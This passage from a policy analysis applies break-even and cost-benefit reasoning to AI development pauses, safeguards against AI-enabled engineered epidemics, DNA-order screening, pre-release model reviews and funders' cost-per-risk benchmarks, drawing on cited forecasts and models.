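In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) suggests that the AI safety community may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. The rationality community, a loose network of people who worried about AI early, played some part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators. NunoSempere thinks this danger is much smaller for some work, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models.

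A pause in AI development can backfire too. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In the model, companies create danger both by training stronger models and by running the ones they already have. A pause stops the first but prolongs the second. It reduces the total danger only if safety research during the pause makes later models safer by more than the extra exposure costs:

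value of a month's pause = m × A − w

Here A is the danger still to come, m is roughly the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the existing model for another month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the danger by 0.117. The value of another month's pause turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the existing model is dangerous and little later danger is left to reduce. If the company gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, safety research slows and the value turns negative sooner, at month 14.8.

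These figures are not evidence that a pause would work. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose m so that a year's pause at the start would cut it to 40 percent, the group's guess for a strict safety regime. But the formula also gives a break-even value for m. At the start, a month's pause reduces the danger as long as safety research is at least about a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumed. In the last two months, a month's pause doesn't reduce the danger even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed. On these assumptions, someone who thinks safety research achieves very little could still support an early pause, but should oppose a late one.

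The calculation includes only one developer. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so a pause longer than that could put a less careful developer in the lead. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adds rivals to the model.

### Epidemics that people could start with AI's help

The test works better on harms that are severe but limited. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

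The experts then considered two safeguards together. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models private and defend them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to check their customers and what they order. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median forecast fell back to 0.4 percent with both safeguards in place.

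That is a cut of 0.85 percentage points a year. At $10 million per death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a loss of $1 trillion, so the safeguards break even at a cost of $8.5 billion a year. This counts deaths anywhere in the world. If the deaths were spread evenly and a government counted only Americans, the break-even cost would be about $350 million a year. A real policy could fail to meet these thresholds, unlike the threshold of 1 in 3.4 billion.

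The $8.5 billion is a minimum, because 100,000 deaths is the smallest epidemic the question covered. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the damage from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. If AI taught laboratory skills to many more science graduates and also helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

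The increase is also 0.85 points, so the two studies differ almost entirely in their estimates of how many people an epidemic would kill. Righetti's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At $10 million per death, a 0.85-point cut is then worth $120 billion a year, 14 times the minimum.

Even this may be too low, because a break-even test needs an average, and Righetti's figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI's help is the median of a range from 1,200 to 305,000. The 5 percent chance of a true figure above 305,000 by itself adds more than 15,000 to the average, and the rest of the range brings the average to at least 22,000. But six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower estimates, with a median of 8,000.

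The forecasts don't show how much each safeguard contributes to the reduction in risk. If screening DNA orders would achieve most of that reduction alone, a rule that keeps AI models private might add little, and it would stop people from downloading and adapting them.

### Screening DNA orders

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates both the costs and the benefits of three screening policies over ten years. It estimates an annual net benefit of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for making screening a condition of EU research funding, and €4.6 billion for a law that covers every seller. The law would prevent €6 of losses for every €1 it costs.

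By those figures, the law would cost about €0.9 billion a year and prevent about €5.5 billion of losses, so it would break even if it achieved only a sixth of the predicted benefit. That margin is wide, but the prediction depends on assumptions about rare attacks and accidents that nobody can check against experience. The cost estimate is easier to check and may be too high. RAND assumed that investigating a suspicious order costs €100, while some companies report that checking a customer costs about $20.

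How much a law can add depends on how many sellers already screen. Experts estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report on American policy. Someone who wants to make a weapon will look for a seller who doesn't screen. TSA's analysts made a similar assumption, that capable attackers would find the airport lanes without scanners. If attackers choose well, nearly all of the risk passes through that 20 percent, so a law could address much more than a fifth of the risk.

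RAND's estimates allow for determined buyers who keep trying, including through sellers outside the EU. The law it assesses comes out so far ahead of the other policies partly because it leaves casual attackers with hardly anywhere to buy.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt its law in 2027. In January 2026, two US senators introduced the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could affect about half of the world's orders, because foreign sellers want American customers. They warn that screening against a fixed list of dangerous sequences may soon be obsolete, because AI tools make it easier to design sequences that are not on the list. Averaging the benefit over ten years could therefore hide a steep fall after the first two or three.

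### Holding back new models for 30 days

Governments could also require outside testers to examine each powerful new AI model for 30 days before its release. The testers' pay would be small compared with the loss from everyone getting each model a month late.

Gan measures the cost of delay by the services customers lose. Under one policy in Gan's model, customers lose 4.7 percent of the value they would have received over five years if there is a year's delay, or about 0.4 percent for each month. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a review, because customers under Gan's policy get nothing during the first year, whereas during a review they would keep using the previous AI model.

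Gan's model has no prices, so converting this into money takes another assumption. If five years of services from the most advanced models are worth $5 trillion to users worldwide, a month's delay costs about $20 billion over the five years, or $4 billion a year. Unless the wait also slows work on the next model, holding back every model doesn't multiply the cost, because users stay one month behind throughout.

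Even if only American lives are counted, the review would need to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 170,000 over five years to break even. Supporters would easily believe that it does this, and nobody could check. Epidemics are a harder test.

| | Epidemic kills 100,000 | Epidemic kills 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in yearly risk needed to break even | 0.4 points | 0.03 points |
| Share of a 1.25% yearly risk | 32% | 2% |
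| Share of a 0.3% yearly risk | More than all of it | 10% |

The review can reduce risk only from the models it covers, and finding problems the company's own tests would have found doesn't count as a benefit. Suppose half of the 1.25 percent comes from models under review, and the testers' work prevents a fifth of that, a cut of 0.125 points a year. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, this cut is worth $1.25 billion and the review fails the test. If it kills 1.4 million, the cut is worth $17.5 billion and the review passes easily.

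People who disagree about the review can therefore argue about how many people an engineered epidemic would kill. If testers started while the company was still preparing the release, and delayed it by only three days, the cost would fall to about $400 million a year. The review would then pass the test in both cases.

### Ranking measures by cost

NunoSempere collected and calculated several benchmarks for funders who rank measures by cost per unit of risk reduction. Each is the cost of cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points.

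The most demanding benchmark is $5.4 million. NunoSempere got it by assuming that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing existential risk, that the total risk was 7 to 30 percent, and that removing all the risk by spending all the money would be a good outcome. The loosest, about $3 billion, comes from imagining a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100 percent to zero. NunoSempere regards a project that costs more than this as grossly inefficient, or as a case of Pascal's mugging.

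Other people's figures vary even more. One contributor to an online discussion suggested $100 million to $1 billion, and NunoSempere once suggested more than $70 billion. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, used a figure equivalent to $20 billion.

The table puts some of these next to figures derived from the cost-benefit studies.

| Benchmark or estimate | Cost of a 0.01-point cut in risk |
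|---|---|
| NunoSempere: fund enthusiastically below this | $5.4 million |
| NunoSempere: technical AI safety research, middle estimate | $27 million |
| NunoSempere: never fund above this | $3 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, preferred estimate | $8 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious estimate | $40 billion |
| Break-even for American lives | $340 billion |
| First $1 billion in Jones's baseline | $830 billion |

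Shulman and Thornley's package easily passes a break-even test but costs more than NunoSempere's maximum. The comparison is a little unfair because the package also covers catastrophes that humanity would survive, but both results can be right. NunoSempere gives the example of headphones that might be worth $6,000 to their owner. A buyer still shouldn't pay that much if a shop sells excellent ones for less than $500. Break-even analysis gives the most that a cut in risk is worth, but a funder wants to know the least it can pay for one.

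The $5.4 million figure depends on how much money funders have and how large they think the total risk is. If they had the same money but thought the total risk was 1 percent, the figure would be about $90 million.

Ranking measures also requires estimating how much risk each one removes, and these estimates are very rough. For technical AI safety research, NunoSempere assumed that the whole field had removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk, with 300 to 10,000 people working for three to seven years each. That puts the cost of removing 0.01 percentage points of risk between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. With such a wide range, a funder can't tell which of two research projects is better value unless the difference between them is enormous.

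Rankings are more reliable when the unknown quantities affect both options equally. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether an AI company that wants more computing power for safety research should take it from its customers or from its research on more capable models. Taking it from customers removes 0.084 units of danger for each unit of lost services, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If the computing power comes from customers and most of the safety work is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent, and taking computing power from customers still ranks higher.

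The total risk has little effect on that ranking, as with cockpit barriers and air marshals. But the ranking depends on how much of the research computing power customers can use once the company has built its most capable model and no longer needs that power for research. The figures above assume that they can use all of it. If they can't use any, they lose less when the company finishes late, and taking computing power from capability research removes 0.111 units, which makes it the better source. People who run data centres could investigate this, unlike the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can look up.

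### What a safety test can measure

Tests can provide evidence about e, the fraction of the addressed risk that a measure removes. Researchers can give one group of novices an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a difficult biology task. They can add a third group that uses a model with safeguards to see how much of the AI's help the safeguards remove.

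Such a trial measures AI's effect on only one of the six quantities in Righetti's model, the share of people who could make a virus. Estimates of the other five still depend mostly on judgment: how many people there are of each kind, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase. The risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are less likely to try than specialists with doctorates.

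A safeguard that halved AI's help in a trial might therefore remove more or less than half of the added risk. It would remove much less if attackers could switch to a model without safeguards. But the trial would still narrow the range for e, which nobody can do for a conference.

Evidence from these tests goes out of date quickly. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had not expected until after 2030. In February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that people with little training in biology could use AI to match or beat experts on tasks done at a computer. In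 July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* cited controlled trials in which AI had significantly helped people with modest scientific backgrounds.

A test result that shows a danger stays relevant longer than one that shows none. If novices can do something dangerous with today's model, they can probably do it with next year's, unless its developer adds better safeguards. But their failure today is only weak evidence that they would fail with the next model, or with today's model once people have learned to use it better.

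Good results for safeguards go out of date in the same way, because people keep looking for new jailbreaks. As e falls, the break-even threshold rises, as it does for bag checks when attackers learn to hide bombs better. Developers can slow the decline by testing and repairing the safeguard with each new model, but an analyst then has to add the cost of that work to C.
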